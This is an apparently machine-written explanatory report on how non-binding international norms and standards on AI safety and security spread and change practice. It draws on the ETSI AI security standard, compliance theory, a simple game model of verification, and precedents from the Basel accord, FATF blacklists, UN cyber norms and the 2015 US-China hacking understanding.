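# International Norms and Cooperation on AI Safety and Security

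## Non-binding norms and how they change practice in other countries

In international cooperation on AI safety and security, governments, companies and international bodies try to agree on how to build, test and protect advanced AI systems, and to spread the results to countries that had no part in the drafting. AI safety concerns the harm a system might do by accident or through misuse, while AI security concerns attacks on the system itself, such as theft of a model or tampering with its training data. Most of the resulting texts are declarations, codes, technical standards and guidance rather than treaties. No court will enforce them, so their effect depends on whether people in other countries choose to act on them.

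A voluntary British code on AI security led to a European standard. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the code for organisations that build or run AI systems, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* set out a plan to submit the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body based in France, as the basis for a global standard, and then update the code to match. ETSI issued a technical specification and then a European Standard, EN 304 223, which national standards organisations approved by vote, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. The standard contains 13 principles covering a system's life from design onwards, and addresses threats such as data poisoning (corrupting the material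 a model learns from) and indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model will read).

Estonia's standards body listed ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) as valid from 31 December 2025. Slovenia's edition, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), came out on 6 January, eight days before ETSI (2026) announced the standard. The British government would soon bring its own code into line with it, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). In a little under a year, a British text had become a national standard in both Estonia and Slovenia. The Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation behind the standard, and an Estonian software firm may ignore it without breaking any law.

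### Norms, standards, guidance and treaties

A non-binding norm is a shared expectation about conduct, usually written, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they distinguish whether a norm exists from whether actors obey it. Part of their evidence for a norm against land mines was that the United States, which continued to use them, felt obliged to explain why it still needed them in Korea. By the same reasoning, a company that feels it must explain why it released an untested model has acknowledged a norm of testing, even though it did not follow it.

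Lawyers call a non-binding norm soft law when states or international bodies have agreed to it. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) use the term to include any non-binding promise that creates expectations about future conduct, along with non-binding interpretations of binding rules. A standard is a technical specification, such as EN 304 223, that a recognised body has agreed by a fixed procedure. Guidance is advice from an authority on how to do a job well, with no signatories and usually no vote. A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law.

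Legal force is only one of the ways in which these texts differ. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, place international arrangements on three scales: obligation (whether the rule binds in law), precision (how exactly it defines the conduct) and delegation (how much authority an outside body has to interpret and apply it). Some of their examples:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
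|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act; technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

Nearly everything governments have agreed on AI safety falls in the last two rows of the table, which is not necessarily a defect. Abbott and colleagues cite an argument by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal that softer arrangements may suit states with diverse interests best. A government can sign a non-binding text quickly, give up little sovereignty, and revise the text once it understands the technology better. Guzman and Meyer add that breaking hard law damages the offender's reputation and retaliating also hurts the injured state, so states may rationally prefer soft law.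 They also think states may make more substantial promises when those promises are not binding. However, Shaffer and Pollack show in *Hard v. Soft Law* that the two kinds of law often work against each other, which is a reason not to assume that every voluntary code is a step towards a treaty.

These norms mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, and the frontier developers that train them. Many of these developers publish a safety framework, a document that names the severe risks they test for and what they will do if those risks appear. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A third-party evaluation is run by someone other than the developer, with enough access to judge the risk. Several governments have institutes for this testing, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center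 for AI Standards and Innovation. Incident reporting means telling a government, another state or another company about a serious failure or near miss. Verification means checking that a party does what it promised, using evidence other than its own word.

### Practice abroad and the stages of uptake

American companies train many of the most capable models, but American practice covers only part of what can go wrong. Developers in China, France and elsewhere also build models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it under another country's laws. Someone trying to steal a closed model's weights will look for the least protected data centre or supplier in any country. Victims may also live in a different country from the attacker. The European Commission has drawn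 up a plan to counter the use of AI to automate cyber attacks and find weak points, according to Telecompaper's *EU rolls out AI cybersecurity action plan*, and such attacks on Europeans can come from outside Europe.

Another country may take up a norm from London or Washington only in part. This section uses four stages to describe how far each instrument below has been taken up. The first is endorsement, when a government or company signs the text or backs it in public. The second is adoption, when it writes the norm into national or company rules. The third is changed practice, when engineers, managers or officials do something they would not otherwise have done. The fourth is lower risk, when harm has become less likely or less severe.

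EN 304 223 has passed the first two stages in Estonia and Slovenia. A catalogue entry does not show whether anyone there has secured an AI system differently because of it. Finding out would take audits, test results or accounts from the firms themselves, which governments collect far less readily than signatures.

A norm can change practice without achieving its purpose. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to its catch quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. Similarly, a developer might run every test on an agreed list and still release a dangerous model, if the list had no test for that danger.

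### How a norm travels

Sharing information is the easiest way to change practice in other countries, because no government has to promise anything. When an agency learns of a new attack on AI systems, it can publish the details, and its counterparts abroad will act on them to protect themselves. But governments are least willing to share information that embarrasses them. In *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Ian Reynolds warns that states may hide poorly performing military AI systems to protect their reputations, or stay out of joint measures to avoid revealing what they have.

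Reputation can instead push states towards compliance. Finnemore and Sikkink give three motives for following a norm that other states already follow: legitimacy (including in the eyes of a government's own citizens), belonging, and esteem. They expect states that feel insecure about their standing to embrace new norms most eagerly. Guzman and Meyer are more skeptical. They note that reputational penalties are limited and unpredictable, that third parties may never see the breach, and that without a neutral judge the injured side cannot credibly show who was at fault.

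Commercial incentives often have a stronger effect. A foreign manufacturer that wants to sell in the European Union must meet EU rules, and those rules rely on technical standards. In August 2026, ETSI opened the approval process for 17 standards supporting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as standards that vendors will have to meet. A ministry, bank or hospital can achieve something similar without legislation by writing a standard into its tenders, which makes compliance a contractual duty for the supplier, wherever it is based. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests that governments make AI companies' eligibility for public contracts depend on how well they have planned their response to a crisis.

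Finnemore and Sikkink argue that some norms spread through professional training, which teaches people what to value as well as how to do their work, and that officials bring those values into government. In one of their cases, the clean-up of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to set up new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Security engineers form a similar network. *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is posted on the certification website of NASK, a Polish research institute. In the slides, the NCSC says it is neither a policy department nor a regulator, so its influence in Poland rests on its expertise.

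A country cannot benefit from these norms if it lacks the means to apply them. Capacity building provides the necessary staff, skills, tools or computing power, and many governments that adopt a norm cannot put it into practice without it. For example, a country that copies a testing rule into law gains nothing from it if no one there can run an evaluation.

Non-binding norms change practice most durably when countries copy them into national law. Legislators who need wording often borrow existing text, and domestic campaigners can cite an international document to strengthen a minority position. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational and backed by weak institutions. According to Abbott and colleagues, a number of countries have since incorporated it into their constitutions, and a binding covenant on civil and political rights spelled out ideas that the declaration had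 only sketched.

Finnemore and Sikkink divide these movements into three phases. In the first, committed advocates persuade a few states. After a tipping point, the norm cascades, meaning that states adopt it because others have, often without domestic pressure. In the last phase, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, about a third of those then existing, and some forty-eight more countries followed in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines reached a third of states, sixty in all, in May 1997, and by December 124 had joined the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink infer from such cases that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have adopted a norm, though they acknowledge that they have no theory of why.

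Counting the states that adopt a norm is a poor guide for AI, however. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and say that a state which neither made nor used land mines was not critical to the ban. The critical states for testing frontier models before release are the few that host frontier developers, but many more are critical for protecting AI from attack, because almost every country runs AI systems. Finnemore and Sikkink also report an argument that clear, specific norms do better than vague ones, which favours a standard like EN 304 223 over a declaration in support of "responsible" AI.

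### Keeping promises without enforcement

These routes explain how a norm reaches a country. An older debate about treaties concerns whether the country then complies. Chayes and Chayes argue that states generally tend to comply, and that force plays little part in this. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and may not work, so states seldom use them. They give other reasons for compliance. Officials don't have time to constantly recalculate costs and benefits, and bureaucracies follow established rules by default. Governments negotiate terms that suit their interests, and sometimes work out what those interests are during the negotiations. Governments also feel obliged to obey the law.

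That last reason is weaker when the text is not law, but the other two apply fairly well to non-binding norms. Once a safety test is part of a company's release checklist, the company will probably keep running it after whoever signed the pledge has left. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that the propensity to comply is an assumption, since nobody can measure the general level of compliance. They defend it as the more useful assumption for someone trying to improve compliance.

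When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually attribute it to ambiguous text, the time that change takes, or the state's inability to deliver, rather than to bad faith. Their example of incapacity is a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent. States sign it, but power stations and drivers produce the gas, and a government needs legislation, detailed regulations, scientific judgement and money to make them cut emissions. Governments that endorse AI norms face a similar problem, because companies train the models.

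Three years later, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that compliance is high but does not mean much. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras have in fact switched to easier pieces. They argue that states likewise choose what to commit to, and that most treaties ask for only modest departures from what the signatories would have done anyway. They would therefore measure the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement moves a state from what it would otherwise have done. They note that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before ratification of the Montreal Protocol, and that where cooperation did deepen, as in world trade, states strengthened enforcement at the same time.

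Some evidence conflicts with the argument made by Downs and colleagues. Treaties at the end of the Cold War cut nuclear and conventional forces deeply with little provision for enforcement, and Downs and colleagues can only answer that the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to say what would have happened otherwise. Still, their warning about selection seems right, and it applies even more to voluntary promises, which a signatory can word to fit its existing habits. High compliance with the pledges that AI companies made at Seoul in 2024 would be little evidence that the pledges changed their behavior if the companies had already planned to do those things.

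But a norm's depth, or how much it requires a party to change, depends on who signs it. A rule that only records what a large American developer already does may be hard for a new company or a small government elsewhere to meet. Countries that adopt such a norm later often lack the skill or money to comply, which is the problem Chayes and Chayes describe. Downs and colleagues are concerned with parties that can easily comply but would gain by not doing so.

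### Two games

Game theory shows which agreements need policing. Suppose two testing institutes must each choose a format, A or B, for recording test results. If they choose differently, neither can use the other's work and both get 0. If both choose A, the first institute gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose B, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. The institutes may argue at length over which format to use, but once they have settled on A, the second gets 2 by keeping to it and 0 by switching, so it will keep using A without anyone needing to inspect it.

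Much of the joint work of government testing institutes, including that of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a coordination game. Guzman and Meyer observe that in such games any method of naming a common solution will produce compliance, and soft law is easy to create. This work has succeeded, but its success is not evidence that the same governments would keep a promise that required them to give something up.

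Now suppose that two states, each home to a frontier developer, decide in every round whether to test new models fully or skip part of the testing. Skipping saves money and gets a model out sooner, while the danger from a bad model falls on both. The payoffs, with state A's first, are:

| | B tests fully | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state earns more in a given round by skipping, whatever the other does. If the game is played once, both skip and earn 1, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and repeating the game can sustain cooperation. Suppose that if either state skips, the other notices in that round with probability q, and that once one has noticed, both skip forever. Downs and colleagues call this punishment, the harshest available, the "grim strategy". Assume also that a state cannot tell from its own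 payoff whether the other has skipped, since the harm from poor testing may appear late or never.

Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a state puts on the next round relative to the present one. If both states always test, each earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A state that skips once earns 4 now. From the next round onwards it faces a stream worth 1/(1 − δ) if its partner noticed and 3/(1 − δ) if not. Testing is at least as good as skipping when

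3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ[q + 3(1 − q)]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives 3 ≥ 4 − δ − 2δq, and so

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q).

The same condition applies to a state that plans to keep skipping tests until its partner notices. The table shows the lowest discount factor that sustains testing. In the last column, the payoff for skipping alone is 5 instead of 4, which changes the condition to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

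| Chance of noticing, q | Required δ, temptation 4 | Required δ, temptation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Even a fairly impatient state will test if skipping is always discovered, but only a patient one will if it is discovered one time in ten. At q = 0 no discount factor below 1 is enough, so the state will not keep its promise. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such payoffs for AI, but for any payoffs ranked in the same order, a lower chance of discovery requires more patience. So does a greater temptation to skip, which is the point Downs and colleagues make about depth. In their model, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two periods, while even permanent punishment cannot support a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

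Downs and colleagues use a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 per cent. If governments are that patient, a chance of being found out (q) of about 0.03 would be enough in the first version of the game, and cooperation looks easy. But δ also reflects the chance that there will be another round worth playing. A government that expects to lose office, or believes the race for AI may be settled within a few years, could behave as if δ were 0.5. It would then cooperate only if it had at least an even chance of being found out.

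Verification makes non-binding promises more credible. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai describes the standard view that international institutions help states cooperate by supplying information about compliance, which allows states to reciprocate and build reputations. On this view, a testing institute with access to models, or a duty to report incidents, can support a promise even if it cannot punish violations. Mengesha similarly argues that transparency about AI without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially, provided that companies and agencies disclose in advance what they would do as well as what would alarm them. Otherwise their announcements risk being promises that are easy to make and that nobody expects them to keep.

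States must respond to violations as well as notice them. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty between the wars, and that domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew about. In the game, punishment is automatic. In practice, a state that punishes another by skipping for ever also lowers its own payoff from 3 to 1, so it has reason to overlook a breach. The game also leaves out false alarms, and under the grim strategy one mistaken accusation would end cooperation for good. With more than two states, each may wait for another to take the loss that comes with retaliating.

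Many international texts on AI combine commitments that are self-enforcing with commitments that are not. A government can adopt a common format for test results, which it benefits from using as long as others do, and in the same document promise to test every model fully before release, which it may have an incentive not to do. Its use of the format therefore does not show whether it runs the tests.

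## Voluntary rules in banking, money laundering and cyber security before AI

Norms on AI are too new for anyone to have measured their long-run effects. But governments had already tried voluntary agreements on bank capital, money laundering and state hacking, and researchers have compared those agreements with what banks, officials and hackers did next. On the whole, countries changed their laws much more readily than they changed behaviour under those laws.

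### The Basel capital accord

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In July 1988 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, approved an accord that set a common minimum for capital of 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, to be met by the end of 1992. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of national supervisors that drafted the accord, could not compel any bank to comply, so each country had to write the ratio into its own rules and check its own banks.

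Risk-weighting means that safer assets count for less. Suppose a bank had lent $100 million to companies, which counted in full, and held $100 million in bonds from a rich country's government, which counted as zero. Its risk-weighted assets were $100 million, so it needed $8 million of capital. A supervisor could calculate this from the bank's accounts.

Many countries beyond those that wrote the rule adopted it voluntarily. *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, says that virtually every country with active international banks introduced the framework. A likely reason is that lenders and foreign supervisors could compare ratios directly, so a bank below 8% would have looked weak when it tried to borrow or open a branch abroad. In September 1993 the committee confirmed that Group of Ten banks with substantial international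 business were meeting the minimum. This is evidence of changed practice as well as adoption, but the committee was reporting on its own rule, and its statement did not cover the many other countries that had copied it.

A bank could also meet the ratio without becoming safer. The accord set capital by category of borrower, as *International banking regulation* explains, and ignored differences between borrowers in the same category. A bank needed $8 million in capital for every $100 million it lent to companies, whether they were sound or risky. It could sell its loans to sound companies, buy loans to risky ones, which pay more interest, and still report 8%. The ratio could also overstate a bank's ability to absorb new losses if the bank counted money set aside for loans already going wrong as capital. In November 1991 the committee had to define more precisely which loan-loss reserves qualified.

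The committee took much longer to deal with differences between borrowers. After the Asian financial crisis, it consulted on a more risk-sensitive version in 1999, 2001 and 2003. It adopted this version as Basel II in 2004, sixteen years after the original accord.

### The Financial Action Task Force

Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money. After the United States made it a crime in the 1980s, American officials realised that their banks would be at a disadvantage if other countries did not follow. They worked with the G7 and a few other European states to create the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse says the FATF has 39 member countries and no legally binding authority. A Lawfare review of the book puts the FATF's staff at only 65.

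FATF's forty Recommendations set out what governments should put in their laws, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and scrutinize riskier ones more closely. Most countries are not members, but they belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same standards. Officials from other member states visit a country, grade its laws from compliant to non-compliant, and separately judge how well its system works. A country with enough failing grades can be put on a public list after it has had time to improve.

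FATF's members did not originally want such lists. In the early years they could not even agree to name the countries with strong systems, according to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020). But in 2000 they listed 16 jurisdictions within four months, and they added eight more the following year. They had removed them all by 2006 and then suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) objected to it. The present system dates from 2010. Most listed countries are on the "grey list", which is for those that have promised to fix their deficiencies. As of 2020, FATF had asked its members to take countermeasures against only Iran and North Korea, so the only official penalty for every other listed country was being publicly named.

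National laws against terrorist financing changed quickly after 2010. Morse counts about 20 countries with strong laws in 2009 and more than 100 about six years later. In 2009, about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed had such a law, and none of those it later listed did. Sixty months after listing, nearly all the listed countries had one, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries over the same period. She finds that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, acted more slowly than some listed countries.

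FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, so they have more to fix, and some would have improved anyway. That alone can hardly explain why listed countries overtook countries that had started ahead. The comparison is less useful for explaining why listed countries acted, because listing brings publicity, specific demands and continued monitoring at the same time.

Morse argues that banks enforce the list. National regulators fine banks that fail to screen risky customers. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore need a measure of which countries are risky, and FATF's list gives them one. Foreign banks delay payments from listed countries, charge more or withdraw. The local banks that suffer then lobby their own government for stricter rules. Morse finds that countries where cross-border banking matters most comply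 fastest. If she is right, a non-binding list gets much of its force from binding law in other countries.

Researchers disagree about whether money leaves listed states. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that international banks moved resources away from them. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran her analysis, which used quarterly data on banks' cross-border liabilities from 2010 to 2015. Her model dropped any observation with a missing value for a control variable such as inflation, which cut the data from 3,288 country-quarters to 656 and the listed countries from 47 to 10. Case-Ruchala and Nance first removed the controls but kept the small sample, and the negative effect stayed about the same size. When they then included all 47 listed countries, with 2,680 observations, the effect was no longer statistically significant.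 They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment. Their simpler model tests only for an association, as they acknowledge, so it does not prove that listing is harmless.

Other studies do find a loss. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used machine learning to estimate the effect and found a large and significant fall in capital inflows. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Part of that study compares flows just before and just after FATF publishes its decisions, which makes it less likely that slow-moving causes, such as a weakening economy, explain the fall. These studies measure different flows from Morse's, so they do not settle the argument over her data, but they make a moderate loss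 seem more likely than none.

A government that expects investors to leave may change its law before any of them do. Case-Ruchala and Nance report that most FATF insiders think the lists are necessary. They also cite other explanations for FATF's influence, including embarrassment in front of peers and the spread of a compliance profession in banks. In some earlier work, Nance found that FATF had more impact when it concentrated on producing and sharing knowledge than when it emphasised enforcement.

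The evidence suggests that enforcement of the new laws is much weaker than their adoption. Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's instruction to criminalise money laundering. Yet a leak from HSBC's Swiss bank showed staff helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. Field experiments have also found that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, with wealthy countries among the worst.

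FATF's own reviews also show a gap between adopting rules and making them work. A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness of FATF Standards* (2022) reports that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the forty Recommendations by 2022. But Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reports that 52% of countries had the laws needed to identify who really owns a company, and only 9% met the test of effectiveness. FATF deserves some credit for grading effectiveness separately, since the laws alone would have looked like success.

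Nobody knows how much the system has reduced money laundering, because there is no good data on how much occurs. Morse says that terrorist attacks become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law against terrorist financing, but she cannot show that the law is the cause, since a government worried about terrorism may also be taking many other measures. The system has also harmed countries with little say in its rules. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks serving local ones now have a single regional bank each, partly because of the cost of these checks, and for a time no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru.

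### The UN cyber norms

In 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) calls them "voluntary, non-binding". Under the norms, for example, a state should not damage another state's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, attack that state's computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use its own territory for wrongful acts. It should also protect its own infrastructure, secure supply chains, encourage people to report software flaws and help other states that are under attack.

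In resolution 70/237, the General Assembly agreed by consensus to be guided by the report, according to the United Nations' *OEWG zero draft* (2021). UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the talks that produced the report the most influential multilateral negotiations on the subject in *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026), though it had advised the group as a consultant.

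It is much harder to say how states changed their behavior afterwards. The experts did not set up inspections or grades, and suggested voluntary measures such as a directory of people to contact in a crisis. Much of the wording also depends on what a government knew or intended. To show that a state broke the norm about attacks from its territory, an accuser has to identify where the attack came from and prove that the government knew. The experts also warned that developing countries might not be able to apply the norms until they had the capacity. Without a baseline or an agreed count of violations, nobody can calculate a compliance rate like FATF's.

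### The US–China understanding on commercial theft

None of the eleven norms forbids stealing trade secrets for commercial gain. The United States pursued such a ban separately with China, using threats. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. Burke (2021) recounts in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that by August 2015 the United States was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that had profited from such thefts. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, sanctions would have overshadowed President Xi Jinping's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent a senior Communist Party official to negotiate.

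In September 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The commitment did not cover hacking for national security. Two months later the G20 adopted almost the same words. Burke thinks the G20 would probably not have done this without the bilateral deal.

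The two governments set up a dialogue, to meet twice a year, that would review how promptly and how well each side answered requests for information about attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Private security companies counted the attacks. For *Redline Drawn* (2016), analysts at the American firm FireEye reviewed three and a half years of records on 72 groups that they believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. They found 262 network compromises, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly figures below come from Segal and Laskai and from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

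| Month | Compromises by the 72 groups |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 |
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| July 2015 | 40 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

The count fell by about 65 from its peak, and roughly 30 of that drop came by July 2015, two months before the deal was announced. FireEye therefore dates the decline to mid-2014. Its analysts attribute the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the military, his campaign against officials who used state resources for their own ends, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. A Lawfare article on the same study puts more weight on the deal, describing a steady decline before it and a rapid drop afterwards.

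The figures fit both accounts. The sanctions threat, Xi's visit, the agreement and a December 2015 army reform that brought cyber units under a new command all came between July 2015 and May 2016. FireEye also noticed a dip just before the visit and suspected that China had arranged the dip to avoid bad publicity. A monthly count cannot separate the effects of events so close together, and there is no similar country without a deal to compare China with. The agreement probably helped, but the threat of sanctions probably contributed at least as much to the decline.

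The count also includes every kind of break-in, whether the hackers wanted a company's designs or a government's military plans, while the two presidents' agreement covered only commercial theft. FireEye's analysts admit that the line is hard to draw for files on subjects such as navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. What they could see also depended on who their customers were, and they would have missed quieter hackers. Some hackers may have moved on to other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a report that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in early 2016.

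The thefts did not stop completely either. *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 3* (The Diplomat, 2017) reports that the security company CrowdStrike detected at least seven attacks on American technology and pharmaceutical firms, starting the day after the deal. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said he thought China was violating the agreement, but that attacks had dropped dramatically (South China Morning Post, *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*). The think tank CNAS (2018) had found fairly limited evidence of blatant violations, partly because the terms were so ambiguous. Segal's *China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property* describes an Australian study that judged China clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany.

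Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of hacking. China may never have meant to stop, and used the agreement to win diplomatic credit for a planned move from easily detected military hackers to more skilled ones in its Ministry of State Security. If so, the agreement changed little beyond the timing and technique of the hacking. Or China may have meant to comply, but lost interest once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. In that case, the agreement worked for as long as China valued good relations with Washington.

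### Features that went with success

The banking and money-laundering rules had more effect than the cyber norms. They also had more of four features: peer review, a market penalty, a measurable rule and a large state willing to press others to comply. AI has each of these features to some degree, but there are too few cases to tell which of them made the earlier rules more effective.

AI safety is weakest on peer review. Government institutes test AI models, sometimes jointly, but there is no system for grading governments comparable to FATF's. FATF's assessors examine a government and publish one grade for its laws and another for whether those laws work. A similar system for AI could start small, with a few countries reviewing how each other's institutes choose tests and act on the results.

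AI developers that fall short on some parts of security can lose public contracts or access to the European market. It is harder to create a market penalty for dangerous capabilities, since customers have little reason to avoid a useful model that might help a stranger attack someone else. Banks were in a similar position with money laundering, and cared about it mainly because regulators fined them. A voluntary list of careless AI developers would probably need similar backing, for instance from cloud providers or insurers with legal duties of their own.

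Auditors can check compliance with some AI rules, such as those requiring a company to control access to a model's weights or run a named test before release. There is no equivalent of Basel's 8% capital ratio for measuring how dangerous an AI model is, and Basel shows the danger of inventing one too soon, since banks could meet the ratio while taking on more risk. FATF's separate grade for effectiveness is the better example to follow.

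The United States was the willing large state in both the FATF and the 2015 understanding, and the Group of Ten filled that role in banking. For frontier AI, the role would have to be filled by a group that includes the United States and preferably China. The two countries held talks on AI in 2026. The 2015 understanding shows how much a norm can depend on relations between their governments.

AI differs from banking in several ways that weaken the comparison. FATF deals with thousands of banks, and most of the countries it lists need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. Only a few companies train frontier models. That makes them easier to watch, but their home governments are powerful and other countries depend on their products, so a threat to cut the companies off is less believable. There are also too few companies for the kind of statistical study that Morse could run on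 dozens of listed countries.

AI also changes faster than these regimes did. Banks had more than four years to reach the 8% ratio, and Morse tracked new laws over five years. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time, so a rule written for one generation could be out of date before most countries have adopted it.

AI evaluations are also harder to reproduce than bank capital ratios, which should come out nearly the same when different accountants work from the same books. Teams evaluating the same model may get different results, depending on the prompts and tools they give it and how hard they try to draw out a dangerous ability. Until evaluators can reproduce each other's results, a developer or government that gets a poor result can plausibly blame the test.

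## 2019 to 2023: shared principles, the G7 code and the Bletchley summit

The first international texts on AI dealt with values. Their drafters expected governments that agreed on what trustworthy AI meant to write compatible laws, and companies to compete to be trusted. Drafting began more than three years before ChatGPT was released, and the texts contained no tests for dangerous abilities.

### The OECD and UNESCO recommendations

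The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, produced the first standard on AI agreed between governments. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, unions and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the outcome in May 2019 as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The 36 member countries signed, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). Agence Europe noted that the signatories included the United States but not China.

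The text has five principles for anyone who builds or runs an AI system. AI should benefit people and the planet. Its developers and operators should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should get enough information to challenge the result. Systems should stay robust, secure and safe throughout their life, even under foreseeable misuse. Developers and operators should be accountable for their systems and keep records that let others trace what happened. Governments that adhere also agree to fund research, build up data and computing infrastructure, adapt their regulations, train workers and cooperate with other countries, including on technical standards.

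An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding. A government that adheres to one makes a political commitment, and the other adherents expect it to do its best to follow the text. The current text also leaves a lot to judgement, because it qualifies duties under four of the five principles with the word "appropriate". Ministers revised the text in May 2024, after a five-year review. They added references to disinformation and deliberate misuse, and called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

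In June 2019, at Osaka, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes some countries outside the OECD, such as China and Russia. Welcoming a text commits a government to less than adhering to it, but China had endorsed much the same values as the United States.

In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They included China but not the United States, which had left in 2018 and did not return until 2023. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists two tools that UNESCO produced to accompany the Recommendation. The Ethical Impact Assessment is for people planning a particular AI project, and the Readiness Assessment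 Methodology is a set of questions for officials about their country's laws, institutions, skills, economy and infrastructure.

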